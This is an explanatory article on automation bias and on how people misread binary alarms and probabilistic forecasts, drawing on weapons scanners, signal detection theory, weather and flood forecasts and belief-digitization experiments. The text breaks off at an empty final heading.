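# Automation bias in go/no-go and green/red displays: why operators read forecasts as certainties

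## Go/no-go and green/red displays: what they show and how they work

A binary display has two states, such as green and red or "go" and "no-go". A machine estimates how likely some danger is and selects the state by comparing the estimate with a fixed value called the threshold. Pilots, plant operators and security guards work with these displays. Psychologists and engineers study them because people often treat the colour as a fact, although it comes from an estimate that is sometimes wrong. The best-known explanation, though not the only one, is automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information themselves.

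The American company Evolv sells an X-ray scanner with a conveyor belt, called eXpedite, and expects teachers, administrators and front-office staff to run it without training in reading X-ray images. A pupil puts a backpack on the belt. If the light is green, the backpack rolls out at the other end. If the light is red, the belt stops, a tablet shows a picture of the bag and its X-ray image, and a staff member looks inside. Evolv advertises that the lights help "limit uncertainty" and "limit subjective decision-making". The light shows staff at once what to do, but not how likely it is that this particular backpack holds a weapon.

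### From the sensor to the colour

The scanner measures each bag with X-rays at two energy levels. Different materials absorb the two levels differently, so the measurements provide information about an object's material as well as its shape. A machine-learning model, a program fitted to many example scans, turns the measurements into an estimate, usually a number that rises the more the contents resemble a weapon. The light turns red if the estimate reaches the threshold and otherwise stays green.

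Other binary displays differ mainly in their sensors. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes how Evolv's Express, a walk-through gate for people, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. A cockpit display may instead estimate a future event. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested a simulated traffic display that alerted student pilots when it predicted that another aircraft would come within three miles. Such an alert is a forecast, and forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach. If two flight paths seem to cross in ten minutes, both crews have ten minutes in which to turn.

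No threshold sorts the cases perfectly, because the scores of safe and dangerous cases overlap. A folded umbrella has a metal shaft and a ceramic knife has hardly any metal, so the model will score some umbrellas higher than some knives. CREATE (2022), a homeland security research centre at the University of Southern California, makes the same point about algorithms that rate airline passengers for extra screening or a watch list. However accurate the algorithm, the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap, so somebody must choose a cut-off that involves a trade-off. *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (Swets, 1992) describes the general task as converting "evidence that is a matter of degree" into a positive or negative decision. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) identifies such problems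 in health care, manufacturing, justice and the military, often with lives at stake.

Signal detection theory, the mathematical account of such decisions, distinguishes a detector's sensitivity from its threshold. Sensitivity is the detector's ability to give dangerous cases higher scores than safe ones, and it depends on the sensor and the model. The threshold determines how the detector's errors divide between misses and false alerts. Wickens and Colcombe ran their traffic alert at two thresholds, each with 80 aircraft, 46 of them on a conflicting course and 34 not. The alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alerts at the higher threshold, compared with 4 misses and 16 false alerts at the lower, so the total was 20 errors in both conditions. Sensitivity also barely changed. A standard measure of it is d′, the distance between the average scores of safe and dangerous cases in units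 of their spread, which was 1.33 at the higher threshold and works out to about 1.4 at the lower.

Who chooses the threshold varies. Designers often set it low, as Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, observe, because they want to be sure of catching every critical event, and they get a large number of false alarms in return. Sometimes the customer has a say. Evolv (2026) states in a sales brief for Express that detection and false alarm rates may vary with "sensitivity settings and venue policies". (The word is confusing here. What the company calls a sensitivity setting is, in the terms of signal detection theory, a threshold: the "more sensitive" setting flags more weapons and more water bottles alike.)

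In October 2022, an Evolv Express gate at one school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, and an attacker stabbed a student with it. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, which accused Evolv in 2024 of making false claims about its gates, said school officials then raised the sensitivity and the false alarm rate went to 50%. According to a summary of the complaint by Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, the gates failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, and false positives rose as high as 50% at settings that could catch more of them. A guard at the gate would have seen the same kind of alert before and after the change.

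A colour carries less information than the estimate behind it. Suppose the bag scanner's threshold is 0.30 and the model gives a steel water bottle 0.31, a kitchen knife 0.97 and a pencil case 0.29. The light turns red for the bottle and the knife and green for the pencil case, even though the bottle's estimate is much closer to the pencil case's than to the knife's. From the light alone, the secretary cannot tell how close each estimate was to the threshold.

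The light also doesn't show the base rate, which is how often the danger is present among all the cases the system judges, or the consequences of each kind of error. The base rate differs between buildings, even when they use the same scanner. If anyone considered those consequences, they did so when setting the threshold, well before the bag was scanned. Some designers restore part of the missing information with a likelihood alarm, which has three or more levels, each indicating a different chance that the danger is real.

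### Hits, misses and the two predictive values

A two-valued verdict about a danger that is either there or not can come out in four ways. A hit is a red light for a real danger, and a miss is a green light for a real danger. A false alarm is a red light for a safe case, and a correct rejection is a green light for a safe case. From counts of these outcomes Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, calculate two pairs of figures that are easy to confuse:

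- Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses), the share of dangerous cases that turn the light red.
- Correct rejection rate = correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms), the share of safe cases that leave it green.
- Positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of red lights for which the danger is real.
- Negative predictive value = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses), the share of green lights for which there is no danger.

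An engineer can measure a weapons detector's hit rate in an afternoon by testing it with sample weapons. A school secretary who sees a red light needs the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a red light means a real weapon. Tests with sample weapons can't establish this because it also depends on how many pupils bring weapons to school.

The phrase "false alarm rate" causes trouble for the same reason. In signal detection theory it means the share of safe cases that turn the light red, but in ordinary speech it often means the share of red lights that are false. A 50% rate in the technical sense would mean that half of all harmless pupils are searched, while in the everyday sense it would mean that half of all searches find a weapon, which would be a very good result for a scanner. The FTC did not specify in its announcement which sense it meant by 50%.

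### Ten thousand bags

Suppose that a scanner judges 10,000 bags, of which 1% are dangerous. That rate is surely far too high for a school, but it keeps the numbers round. The scanner catches 95% of the dangerous bags and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Of the 100 dangerous bags, 95 turn the light red and 5 pass on green. Of the 9,900 safe bags, 495 turn it red and 9,405 pass. The secretary therefore sees 590 red lights, of which 95 (16%) are correct. Of the 9,410 bags that get a green light, 5 are dangerous, or about 1 in 1,900.

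Now put the same scanner, with the same threshold, in a place where 20% of the bags are dangerous.

| | 1% of bags dangerous | 20% of bags dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 1,900 |
| Misses | 5 | 100 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Correct rejections | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| Red lights that are right | 95 of 590 (16%) | 1,900 of 2,300 (83%) |
| Green lights that hide a danger | 5 of 9,410 (about 1 in 1,900) | 100 of 7,700 (1 in 77) |

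The light looks the same in both places, and the scanner is 95% accurate in both. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because, where 1% of bags are dangerous, a light that always showed green would be right 99% of the time.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the same results more quickly if one writes the chances as odds. A dangerous bag turns the light red 95% of the time and a safe bag 5% of the time, so a red light multiplies the odds of danger by 19. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, or a 16% chance of danger. Odds of 1 to 4 become 19 to 4, or an 83% chance. A green light divides the odds by 19. The factor of 19 comes from the scanner's error rates, while the starting odds depend on how common dangerous bags are where the scanner is used.

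Du and colleagues apply the same figures (95%, 95% and 1%) to an airport security officer and explain why people find the calculation hard. The officer may not know the base rate, or may know it but leave it out. The officer may also confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat (95%) with the chance of a threat given an alarm (16%).

Real screening programmes produce predictive values as low as this. From July 2024 New York City tried Evolv's gates at 20 subway stations, and CBS News' *NYC's subway weapons scanning pilot program "objectively a failure," critics say* gives the police department's count of 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. If the knives count as hits, 12 of 130 alerts were right, about 9%. But a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, which had opposed the trial, inferred from the absence of arrests that the knives were legal. If so, the gates found no illegal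 weapons. The negative predictive value can't be calculated from the published counts, because to count the misses the police would have had to search passengers whom the gates had cleared.

Makers sometimes publish an alert rate instead. Evolv reports that eXpedite flags about 2% of bags in early use in education, and presents this as promising for keeping false alarms low. A low alert rate means few interruptions, but it doesn't establish the predictive value. If one school bag in 10,000 held a weapon (an invented figure, and not a low one) and the scanner caught every weapon, a 2% alert rate would mean 200 red lights per 10,000 bags, of which 199 would be false alarms.

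Wickens and Colcombe point out that false alarms also multiply in aviation when hazards are rare and designers want few misses. They add that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of the conflict alarms may be false.

### When to act on a light that is probably wrong

It might seem to follow that the secretary should ignore a red light that is 84% likely to be false. Whether that is so depends on costs. Let *p* be the probability that the bag is dangerous, C(miss) the cost of letting a dangerous bag through, and C(false stop) the cost of stopping a safe one. Letting the bag through has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false stop). Stopping is therefore cheaper when

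(1 − *p*) × C(false stop) < *p* × C(miss),

and solving this for *p* gives the rule: stop when

*p* > C(false stop) / [C(false stop) + C(miss)].

This simplified rule assumes that a search always finds the weapon and that correct decisions have no downside. In practice, somebody also has to decide how much worse an injured child is than a queue at the door. Still, the rule shows where the limit lies. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the limit is 1/21, or 4.8%. The 16% chance of a weapon after a red light is well above that, so the secretary should open the bag even though it probably contains no weapon.

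Obeying the light does less harm than ignoring it or opening every bag, if each needless stop counts as one unit of harm and each miss as twenty. Over 10,000 bags, obeying it produces 495 false alarms and five misses, a total of 595 units. Ignoring it lets 100 dangerous bags through, which adds up to 2,000 units. Opening every bag causes 9,900 needless stops, or 9,900 units.

Du and colleagues explicitly leave such costs out of their airport example. They conclude that the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off an alarm and can spend the rest of the time on other work. It is hard to see how anyone could follow this advice, because the officer can learn which 16 bags matter only by opening all 100.

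Under other conditions, the same rule means the operator should disregard the colour. If 1 bag in 1,000 is dangerous, a red light raises the chance of danger only to 1.9%, which is below the 4.8% limit, so the search is not worth making. If 20% of bags are dangerous and a miss is 100 times as bad as a stop, the limit drops to about 1%. The secretary should then open even the bags with a green light, since 1.3% of them (1 in 77) are dangerous. In both situations, the risk is on the same side of the limit whether the light is red or green, so the school could switch the scanner off without making any decision worse.

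Whoever sets the threshold must also weigh missed weapons against needless searches. In the earlier case of 100 dangerous bags in 10,000, if the scores of safe and dangerous bags follow normal curves of the same width, a lower threshold could catch 99 of the dangerous bags instead of 95, but it would flag about 1,660 safe ones instead of 495. That is about 290 more needless searches for each additional weapon found, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 290 times as bad as a needless search. A higher threshold could catch 88 dangerous bags and flag only about 164 safe ones. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless search, this higher threshold does the least total harm, equivalent to about 400 needless searches. Every threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a needless search, and an operator who obeys the light applies that judgment without having seen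 it.

### Acting as if certain, and automation bias

A secretary might open every flagged bag because missing a weapon would be worse than searching a bag needlessly, or because they believe every flagged bag holds a weapon. An observer who only counts opened bags can't tell which. The difference shows if someone asks the secretary for the odds, or if the next step is more serious than looking inside a backpack, such as calling armed police. High rates of obedience to an alarm are therefore weak evidence that people believe it.

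People can also wrongly follow a machine even when they believe it makes mistakes. Skitka reports in *Automation* that students in a simulated flight task judged an automated aid's instructions to be about 82% accurate on average. They still followed nearly four of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges on the same screen were always right. Under the cost rule, these students had less of an excuse than the secretary because they had a better source of information in front of them.

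That last condition is part of what automation bias means. The term comes from the work of Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots and cockpit computers with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996). In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the bias as "recently documented" and defined it as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

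Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong automated signal or instruction when better information was available. For example, the light turns red and the secretary sends the pupil to the principal, even though the X-ray image on the tablet plainly shows a water bottle. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not signal it. For example, the light stays green and the secretary waves the bag through, even though a knife handle sticks out of a side pocket. Both errors occur when a person fails to catch a scanner mistake they could have caught, so they are distinct from false alarms and misses, which are the scanner's own errors.

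Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, insist that automation bias depends on whether contrary evidence is available. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if there is no contrary evidence at hand. An operator of a binary display who has only the light to go by, and no time or means to find out more, will therefore repeat every error the system makes without being biased in this sense. Any fault then lies with the system or with the people who arranged the work.

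Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. They find two explanations in the literature. Mosier and Skitka's own is that people are saving mental effort. The other is that people trust the machine more than its record justifies. The second explanation fits Skitka's students poorly, because they underrated the aid in their questionnaire answers, when its instructions were 94% accurate, and still followed its errors.

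People come to treat an uncertain signal as certain in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The first is to misread the display. In a deterministic construal error, someone takes a display of uncertainty for a statement of one fixed outcome, as a secretary would who saw "60% weapon" on the tablet and understood that the machine had found a weapon. The second is belief digitization, in which someone reads the display correctly but then reasons as if the most likely possibility were certain. The secretary knows that the bag is only probably dangerous, but plans the evacuation, the call to the parents and the pupil's suspension as if it definitely were. The third is not to check. A secretary who sees the red light and doesn't look at the X-ray image on the tablet may hold no particular belief about the bag. Clearer wording on the tablet can help a secretary who misunderstands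 it, but not one who never looks at it.

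## Mistaking a shown probability for a fixed outcome

Designers can replace a plain green or red light, which shows no uncertainty, with a percentage, a range or a shade of colour that does. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe how some readers then make the deterministic construal error, mistaking the display for a definite quantity such as an amount of rain or a wind speed. Nearly all the evidence comes from weather and flood forecasts, though Joslyn and Savelli suspect that people make the mistake in any field.

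Other failures can look like a deterministic construal error, in which someone doesn't realise that the figure shown is a chance. Suppose the tablet beside the bag scanner shows "60% weapon". A secretary making this error might take "60%" for the size of the weapon. A secretary who knows it is a chance may still disbelieve it because they think the scanner exaggerates, trust it more than the scanner's record justifies, or be bad at working with chances. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 79% of gynaecologists got a patient's odds of breast cancer wrong when they had to derive them from percentages, though they knew they were working with chances. After training in turning the percentages into counts, such as 1 woman in 100, 87% got the odds right.

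*How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) lists this error separately from "within-the-bar" bias, in which readers treat every value inside an error bar as equally likely. Those readers misjudge the probabilities but still recognize that the bar shows uncertainty.

### The temperature experiments

Joslyn and Savelli found the error by accident during the experiments reported in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013). They gave participants forecasts of a daytime high and a night-time low, each with a bracket marking the range that had an 80% chance of containing the observed temperature. In one example, the bracket ran from 38°F to 44°F, with the best single forecast, 41°F, in the middle, and a prominent key explained each number.

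The researchers then asked for the most likely temperature, which was the number in the middle. According to Joslyn and Savelli, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. The bracket showed the range of possible values for a single temperature, not the daily high and low that weather websites often show.

The mistake affected their decisions about heat and freeze warnings. Suppose the best forecast for tonight's low is 35°F and the 80% range is 31°F to 39°F. Somebody who reads 31°F as the forecast will expect frost and issue a freeze warning. If forecast errors follow a normal curve, the chance of the temperature falling below 32°F is about 17%. A warning may still be worthwhile at 17% if a frozen crop costs enough, but this person can't weigh that chance against the loss because they think frost is forecast.

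The researchers first attributed the error to their graphic. They tried two devices that visualisation experts recommend for suggesting uncertainty, a bracket with broken lines and a bar with blurry, transparent ends. They also turned the bracket round so that people would probably read the best forecast first, and moved the key inside the graphic. Participants kept making the error at about the same rate. The researchers then drew a line connecting the day's high with the night's low to show the daily swing separately, but participants still looked for it in the bracket. Another version replaced the bracket with only the best forecast and a plus-or-minus figure. Some participants still made the error, even though they had to calculate the top of the range to do so.

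Removing the graphic worked. The text version, whose wording Joslyn and Savelli (2022) later corrected in *Corrigendum*, read "80% chance that the daytime high will be between 38F and 44F". With text, 94% of participants identified the high and the low correctly, and they made decisions as good as those of people who had the bracket. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, also found that the error disappeared without the graphic. Differences in numeracy only partly explained the error, which is a good reason to treat it as separate from difficulty with arithmetic.

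Text doesn't always prevent misreadings, though. In a study by Fleischhut and colleagues, which Joslyn and Savelli cite, most of the German respondents took a "30% chance of rain" to mean rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. In an earlier experiment, Joslyn and colleagues reduced such misreadings by stating both a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain. "No rain" is hard to reconcile with rain in part of the area.

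Practice with the bracket also helped participants, who made fewer errors after their first trial. Having an experimenter read the key aloud beforehand made no difference.

### Shades of colour and expert readers

Wilson and colleagues, whose work Joslyn and Savelli review, showed professional weather forecasters a chart that used shades of red and blue for the probability that more than 0.01 inch of rain would accumulate. A third of the forecasters read a deeper colour as more rain. Because 0.01 inch is about a quarter of a millimetre, the deepest shade could mean that drizzle was nearly certain, but these forecasters would have expected a downpour.

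Gerst and colleagues tested a climate outlook map, intended for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, on expert users from emergency management, farming, water supply and energy. Orange, grey and blue stood for temperatures above, near and below normal, and the strength of the colour showed the probability. Almost half of the users thought a grey area meant "normal temperatures", when it showed the probability of near-normal temperatures. Pagano and colleagues found a similar mistake in an earlier study of rainfall outlooks. Most of the emergency managers and water experts thought a stronger colour meant extremely heavy precipitation, when it meant a greater chance of a wetter-than-normal season.

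Both maps used colour to show the kind of weather as well as its probability, and Joslyn and Savelli think this combination may be especially likely to mislead. People have also learned from weather maps to read colour as an amount. Public risk scales add to the confusion because they are designed to combine how bad an event would be with how likely it is.

The Homeland Security Advisory System, a US scale of terrorist threat that ran from green to red, had a more basic fault. When Mayhorn and colleagues asked people to rank its colours from most to least threatening, 57.8% gave an order that conflicted with the official one. Five colours can be ordered in 120 ways, so 42% agreement is far better than guesswork, but it is still poor for a public warning. The finding shows that people don't all rank the colours other than red in the same order, though they often see red as the most dangerous.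 This is not deterministic construal error, because these people were not overlooking a probability.

A school that added an amber light to its scanner could run into both problems. The designer might intend amber to mean "less likely to be a weapon", while the secretary might read it as "a weapon, but a small one".

Misreading a map does not always lead to a worse decision. In *Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (2020), some users mistook risk contours for a forecast of how the pollution would spread over time. They made similar decisions to users who correctly read the contours as showing where the air might be bad.

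### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center introduced its "cone of uncertainty" in 2002 to show the probable path of a storm's centre. *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones* (Eicher, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cone's width comes from the Hurricane Center's forecast errors over the previous five years. The cone widens because forecasts get worse further ahead, but to many people it looks like a growing storm.

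Evans, Broad and colleagues, in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty" Graphic*, surveyed 2,847 people in Florida. Of these, 44% wrongly said the graphic showed the storm's size, and 40% wrongly said it showed where damage would occur. Only 18% answered all five questions about the graphic correctly.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The questions were true-or-false, so people who guessed would have been wrong about half the time. The 44% could mean that 44% of respondents misread the cone, or that 12% knew the answer and the rest guessed. Some answers also suggest carelessness or a misunderstood scale, since more people were "most worried" by the letter for a tropical depression, the weakest category, than by the letter for a major hurricane. The sample was also younger and better educated than Florida as a whole.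 Still, if everyone had guessed, only about 3% would have had five right answers, so the respondents did know something.

In an experiment by Ruginski and colleagues, summarised by Joslyn and Savelli, people who saw a storm forecast drawn as a cone thought the damage would increase over time, unlike people who saw a single predicted path. Showing many possible paths weakened the impression that the storm was growing but did not remove it. In later work, people expected more damage at a place if one of the randomly drawn paths crossed it.

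Participants may reasonably give a higher damage estimate for a place that is more likely to be hit, because its expected damage is higher even if the storm stays the same size. For a town on the central line, a widening cone means a lower chance of a direct hit, so a rising damage estimate looks like a misreading. For a town off to one side, the chance can rise as the cone widens, and a higher estimate may be a sensible answer to a vague question. Such problems are common in the field. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation* (Mason, Cook and colleagues, 2024) finds many conflicting results and cites an earlier review by Hullman in which noise from misread graphics and misinterpreted questions swamped whatever the studies could have found.

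Boone and colleagues provide more direct evidence that people read the cone's width as the storm's size. According to Joslyn and Savelli, telling participants that the width "tells you nothing about the size or intensity of the storm" reduced that impression. The instruction could hardly have affected people who had never held the belief.

Some people also treat the edge of the cone as a threshold between danger and safety, which turns a display of graded risk into something close to a red and green light. According to Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher quoted in the University of Miami's *cone of uncertainty graphic to feature more information* (2024), critics complained from the start that people thought they were in trouble inside the cone and fine outside it. In the survey by Evans and colleagues, 48% believed that the forecast was for no damage outside the cone.

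### Why people make the error, and why most studies miss it

Joslyn and Savelli propose that people replace a hard question with an easier one, because thinking about one outcome takes much less effort than keeping several outcomes and their chances in mind. They believe this happens before a person is aware of any choice, and that it is often practical because most decisions come down to acting or not acting. Past experience then determines which easy reading people choose. Someone used to seeing highs and lows on a weather website reads the bracket as a high and a low, and sees no need to read a key.

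The experiments only partly fit this account. Some people added the plus-or-minus figure to the forecast and got a wrong answer, which is odd if they were avoiding effort, although a small sum may be less work than thinking about a range. If they were only looking for the daily swing, the line that showed it should have satisfied them. If the trouble was that nobody reads keys, hearing the key read aloud should have helped. Removing the picture clearly helped in these experiments, but the reason is still uncertain.

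Most studies of uncertainty displays could not have found this error because their instructions or questions mentioned probability. If an experimenter says "this map shows the chance of rain" and asks how likely rain is in a certain town, a participant who would have read deep red as heavy rain now knows to answer with a probability. The temperature experiments exposed the error because the researchers asked for a definite value, the most likely temperature. Joslyn and Savelli recommend asking people what a graphic means before mentioning uncertainty, as Gerst and colleagues did. They also recommend showing each person only one format, since a question about chances would reveal that later displays also show probabilities. Asking people whether they understand is not enough, because in a study by Lorenz and colleagues, how well people thought they understood a graphic was largely unrelated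 to how well they performed.

One can draw only limited conclusions from experiments in which numerical probabilities improve decisions, because many participants knew in advance that they were dealing with probabilities. An operator trained on the display may know this too, but a substitute teacher who takes over the scanner for a morning does not.

### People given one number expect it to be wrong

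People generally don't believe that forecasts are certain, though the name of the error might suggest that they do. In earlier work, Joslyn and Savelli found that people who get a single predicted temperature expect the real one to differ, and correctly expect bigger differences for days further ahead. In the 2013 experiments, Savelli and Joslyn asked participants for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them. Those who had seen only the single number expected a wider range of outcomes than those who had seen the 80% interval.

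So displaying the uncertainty made people more confident in the forecast. If the interval is calibrated, meaning that 80% of temperatures fall inside it, the added confidence is an improvement, because the forecast was better than people had assumed. The students in Skitka's flight task also underrated their automated aid.

This is consistent with the bracket results. A person who mistakes 44°F for the forecast high may still allow for a few degrees of error on either side, but around the wrong number. The finding is, however, evidence against a broader idea that Joslyn and Savelli also mention, a general "desire for certainty". If people simply preferred certainty, they should have taken the single number at face value, and they did not.

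School scanners are a less clear case. Most adults have compared thousands of weather forecasts with the weather, but a secretary may never see a real weapon in a bag, and nobody opens the bags that get a green light. The secretary therefore has little chance to learn how often the scanner is wrong.

### The Grand Forks flood of 1997

The Red River flood of April 1997 became a case study in communicating forecast uncertainty, according to a US National Weather Service official in MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007). It devastated Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, across the river in Minnesota. According to the National Weather Service's timeline of the flood, forecasters issued an outlook on 27 February that the river would peak at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and at 49.0 feet if a normal amount fell. The record, set in 1979, was 48.8 feet.

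The National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) describes how city officials added three feet to the higher figure and prepared for 52 feet. The dikes gave way on 18 April, and the river peaked at about 54.4 feet four days later. The flood caused $3.6 billion in damage in and around the two cities. Fewer than 20 of the area's 5,000 homes escaped, though there were no known deaths there.

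*Service Delivery*, a chapter of the National Weather Service's official assessment, reports that many of the users a survey team interviewed had misread the outlook's two figures as a minimum and a maximum. The higher figure was roughly a median, which the river had equalled or passed in 6 of the 12 years with such outlooks since 1980, including 1997. Later forecasts gave a single figure, which some users took as a ceiling and some as certain, while others allowed for an error of 2% to 10%. *El Niño Policy Issues*, a page of the online textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century, reproduces an analysis by Roger Pielke, who found the same range of interpretations and quotes the local newspaper's report of "a maximum 49-foot crest".

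Only some of this is deterministic construal error. Users who read 47.5 and 49 as the ends of a range made nearly the opposite mistake, since they took two separate scenarios for a statement of uncertainty. The officials who added three feet knew that 49 could be wrong but underestimated by how much.

The forecasts may also have expressed little uncertainty for readers to overlook. The National Weather Service maintains that its products and staff generally included qualifications, but the National Research Council points out that none of the forecasts gave a numerical measure of uncertainty. According to the National Weather Service timeline, even the verbal qualification later disappeared. Until 5 April the bulletins gave 49.0 feet "with normal" precipitation. Then a blizzard brought one to three inches of precipitation, which was already more than normal, so on 6 April forecasters dropped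 the condition but kept the number. They repeated 49.0 feet in every bulletin for eight days while they worked out the blizzard's effect. Many residents had expected the figure to rise after the storm, so the repetition made an increasingly uncertain number look more certain.

The forecasters had no probability to report. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* explains that their river model could not produce an objective estimate of uncertainty. The outlook also included no scenario with more precipitation than normal. But their earlier flood forecasts at East Grand Forks had been off by about 10%, or 4.9 feet for a 49-foot forecast. A forecast of "49 feet, give or take 5" would have shown officials that an error of the usual size could bring the river to 54 feet, and that dikes built for 52 feet might not hold.

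It is unclear whether Grand Forks officials would have acted on it. They had wanted a single number, and the users whom the survey team interviewed disagreed about what they wanted. Some asked for one best estimate and some for a full set of probabilities. Others wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value, which would have served them well in this case. A vivid statement without a number did have an effect. Sales of flood insurance rose sharply after the service told the press to expect "more water than you've ever seen before".

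On this evidence, the forecast was first badly communicated and then misread. The National Research Council concludes that the uncertainties "were neither communicated nor understood", and Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, likewise faults both the forecasters and the people who used their forecasts. Todhunter adds that both groups planned around the outcome they thought most likely and gave too little thought to the worst case. People can plan this way even when they have read a forecast correctly.

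## Reasoning as if the likelier possibility were certain

In belief digitization, people read a forecast correctly but drop its uncertainty at the next step of their reasoning. Suppose a dispatcher's screen shows a 70% chance that a mountain road is clear of ice. The chance of an accident is 2% on a clear road and 40% on an icy one, so the overall risk is

0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 40% = 1.4% + 12% = 13.4%.

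A dispatcher who thinks "the road is probably clear, and clear roads are safe" estimates the risk at 2%. This estimate leaves out the possibility that the road is icy, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the total risk.

Rounding can also exaggerate a danger. If the road is 70% likely to be icy, the true risk is 28.6%, but a dispatcher who assumes the road is icy will estimate it at 40%.

### Drawings, snails and stock prices

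In 1994 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross showed people sets of coloured shapes, each supposedly drawn by a different child. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) describes one problem in which a child called Bob had drawn three of the five triangles. When asked who had drawn a new triangle, almost all participants chose Bob, with about 60% confidence. Participants then predicted its colour from Bob's drawings alone, ignoring the 40% chance that another child had drawn it.

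Johnson and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way about causes as well as categories. Participants read that juga snails make a lake lose both its sculpin fish and its crayfish, while scuta snails make it lose only the sculpin and aspera snails only the crayfish. One lake has lost both, so it has either juga snails or both scuta and aspera snails. Most people think the single cause is likelier.

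Participants also read how often bacteria multiply under each explanation, then estimated the chance of bacteria in this lake. In the first version, bacteria multiplied "occasionally" under both explanations. The second version changed the word to "usually" for the juga snails, and the third changed it for the scuta and aspera pair instead. Compared with the first version, someone who weighs both explanations should give a higher estimate in the second and a somewhat higher one in the third. Someone who digitizes should give a higher estimate only in the second.

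In experiment 2, participants first estimated the probability of each explanation, averaging 66% for juga snails and 34% for the pair. Changing the word for the juga snails raised the average estimate from 60.2 to 70.6. Changing it for the pair left the average nearly unchanged at 59.3, although participants had just given the pair about a one-in-three chance.

Perhaps participants couldn't do the calculation. Experiments 3A and 3B tested this with only two kinds of snail, and participants were told that the chances were about 65% and 35%. Experiment 3A kept "occasionally" and "usually" as words, while 3B added "about 20% of the time" and "about 80% of the time", so participants had every number they needed.

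| Average estimate of the chance of bacteria (%) | "Occasionally" for both | "Usually" for the likelier cause | "Usually" for the less likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| Experiment 3A | 66.0 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Experiment 3B | 34.3 | 64.8 | 48.0 |
| Correct answer in 3B | 20 | 59 | 41 |

When people saw only the 65% and 35%, they again ignored the less likely cause. They raised their estimates by about 14 points to account for it when they were given all the numbers, two-thirds of the 21 points they should have. So they saw that the less likely cause mattered and could use it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a complete set of numbers lets people treat the question as a maths problem rather than rely on intuition.

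The snail experiments are weaker evidence than the flat averages suggest. In experiment 2, the change for the juga snails moved the estimate by only 10 points, so the change for the pair, which had half the weight, should have moved it by about five. Individual answers varied so much that the data can't rule out a four-point shift. The estimates are also strangely high, averaging 60 and 66 even though bacteria multiplied only "occasionally" whichever snails were there. Some participants may just have repeated the 65% they had for the snails.

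The economic version is more convincing. In *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, Johnson and Hill (2017) told participants that analysts gave a foreign government a 70% chance of raising public spending and a 30% chance of cutting it. When neither policy was likely to lift the US stock market, participants predicted a rise of 0.33% over three months. They predicted 3.57% when the spending increase was likely to lift the market, but only 0.37% when the cut was. Johnson and Hill calculated that the last figure should have been about 1.75%.

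One objection is that participants may have reported the single likeliest value of the market, which depends mostly on the likelier policy. Johnson and Hill reply that this would explain the results only if nearly everyone had read the question that way. They also found the same pattern when they asked for the probability of a rise, a question that can't be read that way. In that experiment, though, participants gave the less likely policy only about a 17% chance, so ignoring it would have changed their answers less.

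Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, report the effect across eight studies. These include some of the 2015 results, so they are not all new replications. The researchers made one hypothesis more plausible than another by making it simpler, making it fit the evidence better or stating its probability. Each time, people ignored the less plausible one in their predictions. The researchers attribute this to people's difficulty simulating what would happen in more than one hypothetical world.

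### When people use both possibilities

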